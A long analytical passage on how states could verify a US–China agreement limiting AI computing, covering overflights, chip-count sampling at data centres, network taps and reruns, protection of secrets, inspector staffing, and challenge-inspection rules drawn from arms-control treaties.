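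Thermal sensors on a plane have a larger advantage over satellites. At the treaty's 50-centimetre resolution, an infrared scanner records 49 pixels for every one from the HotSat-2 satellite, whose best resolution is 3.5 metres. An analyst could see which chillers were giving off heat and which were idle. The analyst could not convert this directly into megawatts, but would have a better idea of how much of the visible equipment was in use.

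The observing state can also choose a cold, still night, when warm equipment stands out most. The plane can fly beneath high cloud that blocks a satellite's view, but low cloud remains a problem because the crew can't descend below the minimum height for its cameras. Satellite companies promise more frequent passes, which would reduce the advantage of choosing when to fly.

Perhaps the greatest benefit of a joint flight is that it produces an image the host can't easily dismiss. A government that publishes a picture from its own spy satellite reveals how good the satellite is, and the accused state can still call the picture a fake. On a joint flight, the host's own officers check the camera and sit beside its operator, and the host gets an identical copy of the image. The two sides would not have to argue about whether a row of fans exists, though they may still disagree about what it means.

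A flight can't show which chips are inside a building or what they are computing. Flights are also a poor way to search for undeclared sites. On a 5,000-kilometre route, a camera that covers a strip ten kilometres wide photographs 50,000 square kilometres. China's area is about 9.6 million square kilometres, so covering it once would take about 192 flights, or more than four and a half years at 42 flights a year. Even then, a small data centre would look much like the buildings around it.

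Advance warning also limits what a flight can reveal. An operator can't dismantle a cooling plant in four days, but can stop a training run in minutes and restart it after the plane has gone. A flight is therefore much better evidence of what equipment a site has than of how the operator normally uses it.

### An illustrative clause for AI sites

The illustrative clause below assumes that the United States and China have agreed to limit the computing capacity of each declared site, and that each wants to be able to check the other without asking an international body.

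1. **Crews.** Each party may fly over the other on its own decision, with its own crew, and may bring observers from third states. It keeps two certified planes and a resident crew in the other's country.
2. **Frequency.** Each party may conduct 12 flights in any 12 months, each up to 5,000 kilometres long, with no more than three in any 30 days.
3. **Notice.** The observing party gives notice 24 hours before take-off and hands over the route 6 hours before.
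4. **Sensors.** The plane may carry cameras with a resolution of 10 centimetres and an infrared scanner with a resolution of 50. It may not carry radar or any equipment for intercepting signals.
5. **Zones.** The crew may use all its sensors within 10 kilometres of a declared site, and around five other places of its choice each year. It may pass over each of these twice, in different directions. Everywhere else it must fly high enough to limit its cameras to 30 centimetres, with the infrared scanner off.
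6. **Refusal.** The host may postpone a flight only for weather or safety, for no more than 48 hours, and must explain why in writing.
7. **Images.** Host monitors fly on board. Both parties receive identical copies on landing, and neither may give them to companies or to states outside the agreement.
8. **Withdrawal.** A party must give 12 months' notice to leave, and flights continue until then.

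National crews avoid the risk that an international agency will hesitate to offend one of its most powerful members. They can also choose a route using intelligence that their government would not want to share. An agency's findings would be more credible to other countries, which is why the clause allows third-state observers. Keeping planes in the host country makes flights at short notice possible because crews don't have to cross the Pacific first. American inspectors set a precedent for resident teams when they lived beside the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk.

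The quota is in the text so that neither party can block flights by refusing to agree on next year's numbers, as happened in 2018. If China declared 50 sites and a flight could cover ten of them, 12 flights a year would photograph each site two or three times on average. The Federation of American Scientists says most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, so the observers would see several stages of construction. Extra chillers or turbines can arrive much faster, so the observing party would have to rely on satellites to detect them between flights.

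Counting the flights over any 12 months avoids a long unobserved period at the end of a calendar year. A long gap is still possible, because a party that has used all 12 flights has to wait until the oldest is a year old, so it would be wise to keep one or two in reserve. The limit of three in 30 days protects the host from flights intended mainly to harass a site, but still allows a follow-up flight after a suspicious image. Cost should not be an obstacle, as British flights under Open Skies have cost about £50,000 each.

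Shorter notice gives the host less time to put up screens or move equipment, but it would not catch an operator who pauses his chips. If he stopped work from the moment of notice until the end of a ten-hour flight, he would lose 17 days a year to 12 flights, or about 5 percent of his computing. He would lose less if he waited to see whether his site was on the route. But a site that cooled whenever a plane was due would be suspicious, and thermal satellites could record the change. Notice much shorter than six hours would leave the host too little time to clear the airspace, giving it a genuine reason to refuse.

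The camera limit is 10 centimetres because chillers under a roof have to be viewed from the side, where that limit still allows a resolution of about 30 centimetres. The infrared limit is 50 centimetres, the same as in Open Skies, because that is enough to distinguish one chiller from the next. Radar at three metres would add little to what satellites show. The ban on signals equipment reassures a host who fears that the flights are a cover for electronic spying, but it also means losing some evidence about what the site is doing.

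The zones are the hardest part to negotiate. Excluding military areas would show a state where to hide a data centre, and neither side's generals would accept full sensors everywhere. Under this clause the plane can fly anywhere, but outside the chosen zones the crew gets little more detail than commercial satellites provide. The five extra places let the crew look more closely at suspected undeclared sites. The second pass lets them see both sides of a building, which the Open Skies rule against a plane crossing its own path usually prevents.

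The zones also need coordinates, listed in an annex, so that the host can't redraw them later by reinterpreting a word such as "border". The clause has no separate distance limits for particular regions, and it would have to explicitly bar parties from adding any. Such a ban would have made Russia's restriction over Kaliningrad a clear breach, though it would not have forced Russia to lift it.

Flights can be dangerous, so the host must be able to delay them for safety reasons. A host that wants to hide something will therefore claim that a flight is unsafe. The 48-hour limit stops the host from postponing a flight indefinitely, but it still gives an operator two more days to prepare. A written explanation for each delay would at least make a pattern visible.

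Close-up images of a cooling plant would interest the operator's competitors, so the clause bars the parties from giving them to companies. It also addresses Russia's concern in 2021 that images would reach a state that had left the agreement, because the ban on sharing applies to a state as soon as it leaves. Neither party could be sure that the other obeyed this rule, and a government that finds something alarming will want to show its allies. The parties might accept an exception for images submitted as evidence of a violation.

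Open Skies lets a party leave on six months' notice, which is too short for this purpose. A state that wanted to exceed the limit could give notice, wait, and start building when the flights stopped. A year's notice would force it to wait longer or start building while the other side could still photograph the foundations. Most data centres take at least 18 months to build, so a state that wanted a new site ready on the day it left would have to start before it gave notice.

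## Inspecting declared data centres

Inspectors have to go inside a data centre to learn which chips it contains, because a camera on a plane can't read serial numbers. Access is easiest to arrange at a declared site, where the host has already told the other side what to expect. In a routine inspection, inspectors compare the site with that declaration.

### Who inspects

The American inspectors who lived beside the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk only had to check that it wasn't shipping SS-20 missiles, which the INF Treaty had banned. The factory still assembled the SS-25, a legal missile whose first stage looked much like the SS-20's, so an SS-20 could have left in an SS-25 container. The inspectors X-rayed any container large enough to hold an SS-20 and didn't have to enter the assembly halls. Soviet inspectors in Utah watched a plant that had made rocket motors for the Pershing II,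 a banned American missile.

Resident inspectors at the gate of a data centre could log every chip that arrived or left. They would learn little about what the chips computed, because the results leave by network cable.

New START is a closer model for checking an inventory. Each side gave the other a list of its missiles and bombers, with a unique identifier for each, and inspectors visited bases to compare the weapons with the list. Ten of the 18 yearly inspections were for bases with deployed weapons, and eight were for sites that had only non-deployed ones. Both governments stopped the visits in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. A resident team's inspections would have been harder to interrupt because the inspectors would not have had to fly in.

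The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks other countries' nuclear materials on behalf of its members. As Baker (2023) describes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, a state first declares how much material it has and where. The agency's inspectors then measure the material, compare each facility's layout with the plans, and use surveillance equipment. The opening stock, plus whatever arrived, minus whatever left, should equal the closing stock. Measurement error always leaves a small difference with uranium or plutonium, but chips can be counted, so a chip account should balance exactly.

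Multilateral agreements vary more than bilateral ones in who carries out inspections. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026), which also used the Alva Myrdal Centre's database, found that 58 of 61 bilateral mechanisms relied on the parties' own inspectors, but only 53 percent of multilateral ones did. The other multilateral mechanisms relied on a body created by the treaty or on an existing outside organisation. Such bodies carried out 9 of the 13 challenge verifications in the database, although they ran only about a fifth of all mechanisms.

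These figures come from a short research sprint and record what governments chose, not whether it worked. The 58 cases are far from independent, since Washington and Moscow negotiated many of them with each other.

Past inspections don't clearly favour either model. Baker found no known major failure in the strongest version of each, which were the American–Soviet inspections and the IAEA's system after states gave the agency wider powers. But few attempts at serious cheating are known, and nobody can count those that went unnoticed. The IAEA's earlier system repeatedly missed undeclared facilities because its designers had concentrated on declared ones.

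For an agreement between only the United States and China, mutual inspection of declared sites seems better than a separate inspectorate. Each government could send people it trusts and start without waiting for a new agency. If many states joined, most would lack the experts to carry out inspections, and they would need an inspectorate or have to rely on what the two powers told them.

### A visit to a site with 100,000 chips

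No treaty prescribes how to inspect a data centre, but existing practice suggests a procedure. Suppose the host has declared 100,000 H100s in 12,500 servers of eight chips each, drawing 150 megawatts in all.

1. **Check the declaration.** The host hands over a floor plan, a network diagram, its power and cooling records, and a list giving every chip's serial number and position. The inspectors compare the list with sales records and with the declarations for other sites, where the same serial number should not appear.
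2. **Walk the building.** They look for rooms that are missing from the plan and count the servers.
3. **Check a sample of chips.** The inspectors pick chips at random from the list. A technician opens each server, and an inspector reads the serial number and looks for signs of tampering.
4. **Compare power and cooling.** If the substation and chillers could support 200 megawatts, the inspectors ask what the other 50 are for. At 1.5 kilowatts each, they would supply another 33,000 H100s.
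5. **Trace the network.** The inspectors check which chips can exchange data and follow every cable that leaves the building. An extra fibre could connect the site to an undeclared one.
6. **Test what the chips ran.** This is the hardest step and needs equipment that the host has let the inspectors install beforehand.

Software could report all 100,000 serial numbers in minutes, but the host controls the software and could make it report false ones. Opening servers is slower. If a pair of inspectors needs 20 minutes for each check, 300 checks would take one pair 100 hours, or five pairs 20 hours.

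The power comparison can't replace the chip count, because a thousand missing chips would change the load by about 1.5 megawatts, or 1 percent of the total, and a shift in the weather or workload could easily hide that.

### What a sample of 300 chips can show

If a fraction *p* of the chips are missing or altered and inspectors check *n* chosen at random, the chance that they find at least one is:

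1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With 1 percent of the chips wrong and 300 checks, this gives 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from MIRI, tabulates the same calculation for other samples:

| Items checked | Chance of finding at least one if 1% are wrong | If 0.1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
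| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

The size of the site hardly affects these percentages. A sample of 300 is about as likely to reveal that 1 percent of the chips are missing from a site with a million chips as from one with 100,000, but 1 percent of a million is 10,000 chips. Inspectors therefore have to decide first how many missing chips would matter. To have a 95 percent chance of noticing a loss of that size, they need roughly three times as many checks as the total number of chips divided by the number missing. At the example site, that means 300 checks if 1,000 missing chips would matter and 3,000 if 100 would.

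The number of chips that matters depends on the agreement's limit. A thousand H100s could exceed the lowest proposed limit within a month but would pose no risk of exceeding the highest. The IAEA bases its checks on a "significant quantity", the amount of nuclear material from which a state might make a bomb, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. An AI agreement would need a similar figure for chips.

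The calculation depends on several assumptions that a cheating host would try to violate. The host must fix its list before it learns which chips the inspectors will check, or it could move good chips into those positions. Chips must also stay in place during the inspection, which requires sealing the racks or watching the doors. A state with several sites could move chips between them, so inspectors might have to visit more than one on the same day.

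Inspectors also have to recognise a bad chip when they check it. An empty slot is obvious, but a chip with an altered security feature may look normal. If inspectors recognise only half of the bad chips they check, the chance of finding at least one in 300 checks falls from 95 to 78 percent.

Inspectors should spread their 300 checks across as many servers as they can. Opening 38 servers and checking all eight chips in each, for a total of 304, would be quicker. But if the host had removed whole servers, amounting to one percent of the total, a sample of 38 would have only a 32 percent chance of including a missing one.

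A sample drawn from the list will never include a chip that isn't on it. To find unlisted chips, inspectors also have to choose places in the building at random and check whether the chips they find there are on the list.

A discrepancy doesn't prove a violation. Chips fail and technicians replace them, so a careless operator could easily have a list that is 1 percent wrong. A sample of 300 would then contain three innocent mismatches on average. The host could avoid this by updating the list at every replacement and keeping the broken chips for inspectors to see. If mismatches remained unexplained, the inspectors would need the right to extend the sample on the spot.

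### Checking what the chips computed

Inspectors could find all 100,000 chips in place even if those chips were training a forbidden model. Compute accounting could rule this out by rerunning declared work, but two rivals would have to trust the same machines with their secrets.

In one of the schemes that Harack and colleagues think are possible, states install narrow-purpose monitoring hardware in data centres and build a "mutually verified data center". Both sides examine this facility, which processes confidential data without revealing it to either.

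Cankaya recommends giving up on chips that both sides trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing how it treats the silicon, without adding any circuitry, and that the change is nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Specialists in nuclear verification spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and according to Cankaya succeeded only with extremely simple chips. In his system, each side brings computers that it trusts itself, and they check each other's results:

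1. A glass splitter copies the data passing between a group of AI chips and the outside world. Splitters have no electronics, so both sides can inspect them.
2. A device called a network tap turns each batch of data into a hash, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the data but doesn't reveal them. Only the hashes go to the verifier. The host recomputes each one to make sure that the tap has sent nothing else.
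3. The host keeps the data and a record of what they were for.
4. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random, and the host has to bring the matching data into a sealed room on its own site.
5. Inside, at least three small computer clusters rerun the work separately. The host trusts one, the verifier another and a third party the third. They compare the results with the original output and check whether the work was allowed.
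6. If they agree, only a short verdict leaves the room.

The host can't rewrite its records afterwards, because altered data would no longer match the hash. If it can't produce the data, it fails the check. If the rerun gives a different output, the cause could be a false record or a technical fault, and Cankaya leaves negotiators to agree on how to investigate. They would need a procedure that takes possible cheating seriously without treating every malfunction as deliberate.

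An honest rerun can also give a different result, because AI chips round their results and adding the same numbers in a different order can slightly change the total. Cankaya proposes that the host log what determines the order, including the type of chip, the software and how many requests the chip processed together. He has used this method to reproduce a small model's output exactly, though he hasn't yet optimised the software for speed.

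The sampling formula applies to computations as well as chips. If 300 randomly chosen pieces of work all pass, the verifier can be 95 percent confident that less than about 1 percent of the recorded work broke the rules. In Cankaya's example, a fleet of 200,000 chips answers 17 billion requests a day, and if roughly 11,000 checks find no violations, that rules out violations in more than 0.028 percent of requests.

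That still leaves room for almost 5 million forbidden requests a day. The limit would make it hard to divert a large share of the fleet to secret training, but it would do little to stop somebody who wants help with a weapon and needs only a few thousand answers. Cankaya calls forbidden uses of a permitted model the hardest violation to detect. Random checks would have to be combined with software that searches for suspicious requests and resists attempts to fool it.

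Training is harder to check than serving users. A group of a few hundred chips can serve users on its own, so a network tap at the edge of the group captures the questions and answers. Training traffic mostly stays inside the cluster, so a tap around the whole cluster might capture little between the start of a run and when the operator saves the model. A tap inside the cluster has to handle much faster traffic.

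Taps at a data centre's boundary cost far less than taps on its internal traffic. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates the upfront cost of boundary taps at less than 0.01 percent of the upfront cost of the data centre, or under $500,000 for a $5 billion site. He expects that internal taps would need to be introduced gradually. Taps could in principle go on each chip's links, but an appendix to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says this would be very difficult and warns that taps farther from the chips capture less traffic.

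A host could also do secret work on monitored chips and hide the results in ordinary-looking traffic. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes measuring how much information could be hidden this way. The better a permitted computation predicts each piece of output, the less hidden information that piece can carry.

Results might also leak out by other routes, such as radio signals or fluctuations in the power line. Cankaya thinks that reducing these leaks to below a few kilobits per second is much more realistic than eliminating them. At 1 kilobit per second, sending out a 2-terabyte model would take about 500 years, but a thousand-word answer would take less than a minute. The taps and shielding would make it very hard to smuggle out a newly trained model by these routes, though the model's answers would be much easier to smuggle out. Guards would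 still have to stop anyone from carrying the model out on a drive.

### Using several methods together

The appendix on taps belongs to a longer RAND working paper in which Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) advise against relying on any single system. They propose six "layers", each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own if fully developed:

| Layer | What the verifier gets | Main weakness |
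|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Records of what each chip did | The verifier has to trust the chip's supplier |
| Network taps | Data that chips exchange | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Analog sensors | Power use and similar measurements, to compare with the declared work | Unsolved technical problems; probably needs separate trusted computers |
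| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between people's accounts | Staff may lie well |
| National intelligence | Information from spies, intercepted signals and hacking | Other states can't easily check it |

Combining the layers helps most if they fail for different reasons. Three independent methods that each catch a violation 60 percent of the time would together catch it 94 percent of the time. Taps and sensors aren't fully independent, because both need somebody to install them correctly and stop the host from tampering with them. A host that corrupted the guards might defeat both at once.

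Interviews depend much less on the guards. Inspectors already at the site could separately interview the people who scheduled the largest jobs, bought the power and replaced the chips, and compare their answers with the records. A technician who doesn't know what the host is hiding may reveal it by accident.

### What is ready and what is not

Inspectors could count chips, read meters and interview staff as soon as a host let them in, but methods for checking a hostile state's computations are still mostly being researched.

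| Task | State of the technology in 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Count chips and compare power and cooling | Usable now | Agreed access and trained people |
| Tap traffic at the site's boundary | Ordinary taps are on sale, and stock exchanges use them | A version that has survived attacks by experts, and a hard-wired filter for hidden signals |
| Tap traffic between chips during training | Under study | Proof that optical splitters work at these speeds under realistic conditions |
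| Rerun a model's answers exactly | Demonstrated on a small model | Faster software for large models |
| Compare results in a sealed room | A design with partial precedents in nuclear verification | A secure way to install, power and operate the room |
| Replace the room with zero-knowledge proofs, which confirm a computation without revealing its data | Demonstrated on a model with 13 billion parameters | Much faster proofs that also reproduce the chips' rounding |

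Harack and colleagues rate rules on data-centre computations as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort, though elsewhere they say this appears possible "within a few years". Baker and colleagues give no date and say hosts will probably be able to get around the technical layers until research has made substantial progress. Cankaya wants a system that states could deploy in weeks or months, but this is a design requirement and doesn't indicate when the design will be finished.

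The five years depend on work that has barely begun. According to the documentation of *Fides*, an open-source program for testing such checks, the hardware firm Amodo Design graded 17 areas of engineering work that taps and reruns require. It rated 4 as active, 6 as not started, 7 as not on track and 1 as uncertain. These ratings add up to 18, not 17, so at least one of the numbers is wrong, but either way most of the work is behind.

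Delaying an AI agreement until all of it is ready would be a mistake. Baker points out that the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA inspected research reactors before it covered all of a country's nuclear facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union inspected intermediate-range missiles before the long-range ones they cared about more. An AI agreement could start with chip counts and add taps later, although its early limits would have to be ones a chip count can check.

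### Keeping secrets from the inspectors

A host will not open its most valuable buildings to a rival's experts without some protection for its secrets. Managed access rules let the host hide sensitive information as long as inspectors can still determine whether it is complying. Under New START, inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid their shape. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host put away sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers during a challenge inspection.

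At a data centre, the host could ban inspectors' phones and storage devices and have its own technician open each server, with everything covered except the label. It could take any photographs itself and give the inspectors copies. It could also screen off equipment, as long as the inspectors could ask to see behind some screens chosen at random. If the host refused such a request, it would have to offer another way to answer the same question, because otherwise an operator could hide undeclared chips by claiming trade secrecy.

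These precautions protect some secrets better than others.

**Model weights**, the numbers that make up a trained model, are worth stealing, but inspectors cannot memorise them and are unlikely to leave with them if they never touch a working computer. A greater danger is that inspectors learn where the site stores the weights and how its guards work, and that their government later uses this information.

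**Chip designs** are harder to protect because an engineer can learn things that may interest a competitor by looking, such as how a circuit board is laid out or cooled. The network is the most difficult case because inspectors have to check how an operator connects its chips, which can be a trade secret. They might have to settle for confirming the number and capacity of the links.

**Customer data** are safe during a chip count but may not be during a rerun, because the sample being rerun includes real people's requests. Cankaya's sealed room keeps these requests on the host's site, and no person needs to read them, but the verifier's own computer processes them along with the model weights. The host's best reason to object is that it has to let in a machine that may have been built to steal its data.

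The splitters and one-way links are supposed to make theft useless by controlling everything the machine sends out. Cankaya admits that they can't control quite everything. A malicious machine could send its owner one bit of information by either giving a wrong answer on purpose or not. An encryption key may be only 256 bits long, so 256 deliberate errors could reveal the key to a file that spies had already copied. Cankaya proposes an agreed limit on errors. With a limit of ten a year, leaking the key this way would take more than 25 years.

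In response to the secrecy objection, Baker argues that states have accepted similar risks before. Nearly all of them disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. They also allowed foreign inspectors close to secret equipment. He concludes that the concerns about AI would become manageable if engineers developed private and secure inspection methods.

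This reply is strong for chip counts, which expose less than a visit to a missile base, but weaker for reruns. A thief can copy a model without removing the original, so the owner might never know, whereas nobody could have carried a warhead out of a Soviet base unnoticed. Harack and colleagues regard this kind of conflict between transparency and security as the central political challenge for some AI agreements. A host could reasonably admit people to count its chips but refuse the machines that rerun its work until experts have spent a long time trying and failing to steal secrets through such a system.

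### Finding enough inspectors

There are no professional AI data-centre inspectors to recruit. If two countries each declared 50 sites, and each site received four visits a year from ten inspectors staying five days, each country would need to supply 10,000 inspector-days a year. If each inspector spent 100 days a year on site, each country would need about 100 inspectors. Baker's rough calculations suggest that the direct costs of inspecting AI chips would be roughly similar to, or lower than, those that states accept for nuclear inspections.

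Permanent monitoring would take far more people. Cankaya's system automates the checks on computations, but it requires continuous monitoring of who enters a data centre and which devices they touch. Cameras could do part of this. Stationing a team as large as the one at Votkinsk at each of 50 sites would require 1,500 people to live abroad.

Most inspectors wouldn't need to be AI experts. A technician could probably learn to check serial numbers and seals in a few weeks. People who understand training runs, fast networks and attacks on hardware well enough to notice a clever deception would be in short supply. Many of them work for the companies that inspectors would visit, or for competitors, and earn more there than a government is likely to pay. A host would also have good reason to refuse an inspector who had just left a rival laboratory or might soon join one. Cankaya says a lack of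 people is already holding back research on verification, before anyone has tried to staff an inspectorate.

Governments could train inspectors at home before any treaty exists. Chennery and colleagues recommend starting with governments' oversight of their own AI laboratories while preparing for an international inspectorate. A foreign rival would have little reason to believe the results, but inspectors would learn how long it takes to check 300 chips and how many innocent mismatches a well-run site has. Both sides would need to know this before they could agree on what counts as suspicious.

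## Demanding entry to a suspected site

Routine inspections cover buildings that the host has reported. A state that suspects its rival of keeping AI chips in an unreported building therefore needs a right to demand entry at short notice. Agreements on troops, chemical weapons and nuclear material all provide some form of this right. They differ mainly in who can stop a requested inspection.

### One state asks and the host must agree

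In September 1986, 35 states from both sides of the Cold War and from neutral Europe adopted the OSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference* (1986). It required them to announce large military exercises in Europe in advance. A state that doubted another's compliance could inspect the area where it believed troops were gathering. The inspecting state had to give its reasons, but a dispute over those reasons could not prevent or delay the inspection.

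The host had to agree within 24 hours of a request and let the team into the country within 36 hours. Up to four inspectors could then spend 48 hours in the area, on the ground, in the air or both, with their own maps and cameras. The right was unilateral because the host could not refuse a request within the quota and no other state had a vote. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* (1986), the Soviet Union had never before accepted automatic inspection of conventional forces deep inside its territory.

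The Soviet concession was limited. No host had to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same state. Inspectors had no right to enter defence installations, military vehicles or places normally closed to visitors. They could do their job without going indoors because they were looking for tanks and soldiers in open country. Under the same rules, a team looking for AI chips at a military site would not be allowed in. The document was a political commitment and not a treaty, so a state could refuse an inspection without breaking the law.

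The Vienna Document, which replaced it in 1990, kept the right to inspect. The OSCE's current version, from 2011, also provides for evaluation visits, in which one state checks the information another has given about its military units.

### A vote to stop and a vote to start

*Article IX* of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives each member "the right to request an on-site challenge inspection". The *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996) gives each member "the right to request an on-site inspection". Although the wording is almost identical, the two rights work very differently because the treaties set different procedures for handling a request.

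Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a requested inspection goes ahead unless the 41-member Executive Council votes to stop it within 12 hours of receiving the request. The council may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. Stopping the inspection takes three-quarters of all members, or 31 votes, and neither the state that requested it nor the state to be inspected may vote.

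Under the test-ban treaty, an inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 of the council's 51 members vote for it within 96 hours of the request. Again, neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

Abstaining has the same effect as voting against an inspection on the test-ban council, but the same effect as voting for one on the chemical weapons council. Suppose that 40 percent of each council's members favour an inspection, 20 percent oppose it and the rest abstain. The test-ban council would have about 20 votes in favour, too few to approve the inspection. The chemical weapons council would have about 8 votes against, too few to block it, so the inspection would go ahead.

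The voting rule matters because most members of a council have little to gain from taking sides in a dispute between two other states. A powerful state accused of secret nuclear testing only has to persuade 22 governments not to vote for an inspection, and abstaining may be enough. If it were accused of making chemical weapons, it would have to find 31 governments willing to call the accusation baseless. Calling an inspection right "mandatory" or "anywhere, anytime" would do little for a state that still had to win a vote before using it.

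Under the test-ban treaty, an inspection needs the council's approval to begin, but it then continues unless a majority of the council votes to end it. Inspectors report on their progress within 25 days of the approval. They need a majority vote in favour to drill or to stay beyond 60 days.

The treaties also differ in what evidence can support a request. Under the test-ban treaty, a request must be based on data from the treaty's monitoring stations or on technical information that a state has lawfully collected by national technical means. An engineer's testimony would not be enough on its own. That rule makes sense for explosions, because instruments can detect the ground shaking, but an informant may be the best source on a hidden data centre. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires the accusing state to provide "all appropriate information", a standard that would suit an AI agreement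 better.

Both treaties deal with false accusations afterwards. The chemical weapons council can consider making an abusive accuser pay for the inspection. The test-ban council can also suspend the accuser's right to request inspections or to sit on the council. Penalties like these discourage harassment without requiring a vote before every inspection.

### The IAEA's two routes

In the nuclear system, the IAEA itself asks for access when a host's declarations and the agency's routine inspections leave a question unresolved, so no state has to make an accusation. Under the standard safeguards agreement from the early 1970s, the agency can call for a special inspection at places it doesn't normally visit, but it must first consult the host and obtain its agreement. If the host refuses, the agency's 35-member Board of Governors can declare that access is essential and urgent, but it can't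 force the host to let inspectors in.

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found a nuclear weapons programme in Iraq that the IAEA's routine visits had missed. The IAEA's Board responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that more than 140 states have since brought into force. It lets inspectors visit many more places, usually with 24 hours' notice. If they are already at a nuclear site, they can ask to see another building there with two hours' notice. Inspectors don't need a vote to make these requests, and the host can treat them as routine because nobody has accused it of anything.

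The Additional Protocol gives weaker access rights outside declared sites. The agency may name any location in the country where it wants to take environmental samples, such as dust that might contain uranium. But a state that can't provide access may offer a neighbouring location or another way of answering the agency's question.

The table compares these rights with the challenge clause in MIRI's draft treaty.

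| Right | Who decides | Time before entry | Yearly limit for each host | Who inspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm Document | The state that asks | Into the country within 36 hours of the request | 3, and 1 from any one state | Up to 4 people from that state |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | The state that asks, unless 31 of 41 council members vote to stop it | At least 12 hours' notice, then up to 108 hours after arrival | None | An international team without nationals of either state |
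| IAEA special inspection | The agency, with the host's agreement; its Board can demand access | No fixed time | None | Agency staff |
| Additional Protocol | The agency | Usually 24 hours' notice; 2 hours on a site that inspectors are already visiting | None | Agency staff |
| Test-ban treaty | At least 30 of 51 council members must vote for it | Into the country within 6 days of the request | None, but only one inspection at a time | An international team |
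| MIRI's draft | A majority of the council | 24 hours after the agency calls for the inspection | 20, which a council majority can change | Agency staff whom both states have approved |

The test-ban treaty's rule against simultaneous inspections could limit how many inspections a host receives. One inspection can last up to 130 days with an extension, so a host would receive fewer than three a year if each ran to the limit.

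Chennery and colleagues found that treaties tend to give inspectors from international institutions broader access to an area, while states inspecting each other get more detailed access to particular items. A search for hidden AI chips needs both kinds of access, since inspectors must first find the right room and then read the chips' serial numbers.

### How states have used these rights

American officers carried out the first Stockholm inspection in August 1987, at a Soviet exercise near Minsk. Schärli, who took part in the Stockholm negotiations, counted 18 inspections in all. The reports suggest that states generally meant to apply the rules properly, though he mentions rumours that some inspections did not follow the spirit of the agreement.

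Inspections became routine under the Vienna Document. From 1992 to 2012, states carried out an average of 90 a year, along with 45 evaluation visits. Inspections continued for a time after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and in April 2015 Russian inspectors used the document to attend a NATO exercise off Scotland. But a host can give inspectors access only to territory it controls. Foreign teams carried out 19 verification visits in Ukraine between the start of the war in 2014 and that October, none of them in areas the government had lost.

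North Korea refused the IAEA's best-known request for a special inspection. In 1992 it told the agency that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990, but the agency's samples suggested that it had done so several times. American satellite images also showed two undeclared sites at the Yongbyon nuclear complex that appeared to store waste, which might have revealed how much plutonium North Korea had made. When the agency asked to inspect them in February 1993, North Korea refused, saying they were military sites.

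The Board gave North Korea a month to comply. Within weeks the country announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the Board referred the case to the UN Security Council, which urged North Korea to cooperate but imposed no sanctions. A deal with the United States in 1994 froze the reactor at Yongbyon and put off the question of the two sites. The demand had exposed the problem, but nobody was willing to force entry, and the agency never carried out the special inspection. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

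No state appears to have requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention since it took effect in 1997, although the treaty's voting rule strongly favours the accuser.

The threat of a challenge inspection may deter some violations, and that is the most favorable explanation for why no one has requested one. But the convention's own investigators concluded that the Syrian air force used sarin and chlorine after Syria joined in 2013, and even then nobody requested a challenge inspection.

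Andersson Sundén and colleagues think states don't use such procedures when the violator's patron is a great power. Russia was Syria's patron, but it could not have stopped an inspection without 30 other votes on the council. A patron can still retaliate against the accuser, or veto punishment at the UN Security Council after the inspectors report. If that is why no state asked for an inspection, a better inspection clause would not have helped much.

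States also have gentler options than a formal challenge. The convention encourages members to ask each other for explanations first, and the member asked has ten days to answer. Special fact-finding missions handled Syria's case, so no single government had to make a formal challenge. The United States has publicly accused Russia and Iran of violating the convention but has not requested an inspection of either.

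Another explanation is that accusers fear an inspection that finds nothing. An accuser has to reveal some of what it knows, and the host has days to remove evidence. If the inspectors then find nothing, the accused state has an international report in its favour and the accuser may have lost an informant. This explanation seems the most convincing because it applies even where there is no patron. It would also help explain why states used the Vienna Document so often, since a visit that found nothing unusual embarrassed nobody. Under an AI agreement, each side could likewise be expected to use some of its inspections every year, whether or not it suspected anything.

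### Why MIRI's clause is not unilateral

In MIRI's draft *Article X*, a party that suspects a violation may ask the treaty's agency for a challenge inspection. The agency's Executive Council then considers the evidence and can ask for more, propose an inspection or drop the matter. A majority of the council must approve any inspection. Once the agency calls for one, the host has 24 hours to let the inspectors in.

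This right lets a party request an inspection but not send its own inspectors. It doesn't meet the definition of a unilateral right because other governments have to vote for the inspection. Abstentions would help the accused state, as they do under the test-ban treaty. *Article X* doesn't bar the accuser or the accused from voting, so an accused state with a seat on the council could vote against being inspected.

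The problem would be worst with a small council. In MIRI's longer proposal, Scher and colleagues would start with the United States and China as the only members. If the majority rule applied to that council, both would have to vote yes, so the two states that most need to check each other could each veto inspections of their own territory.

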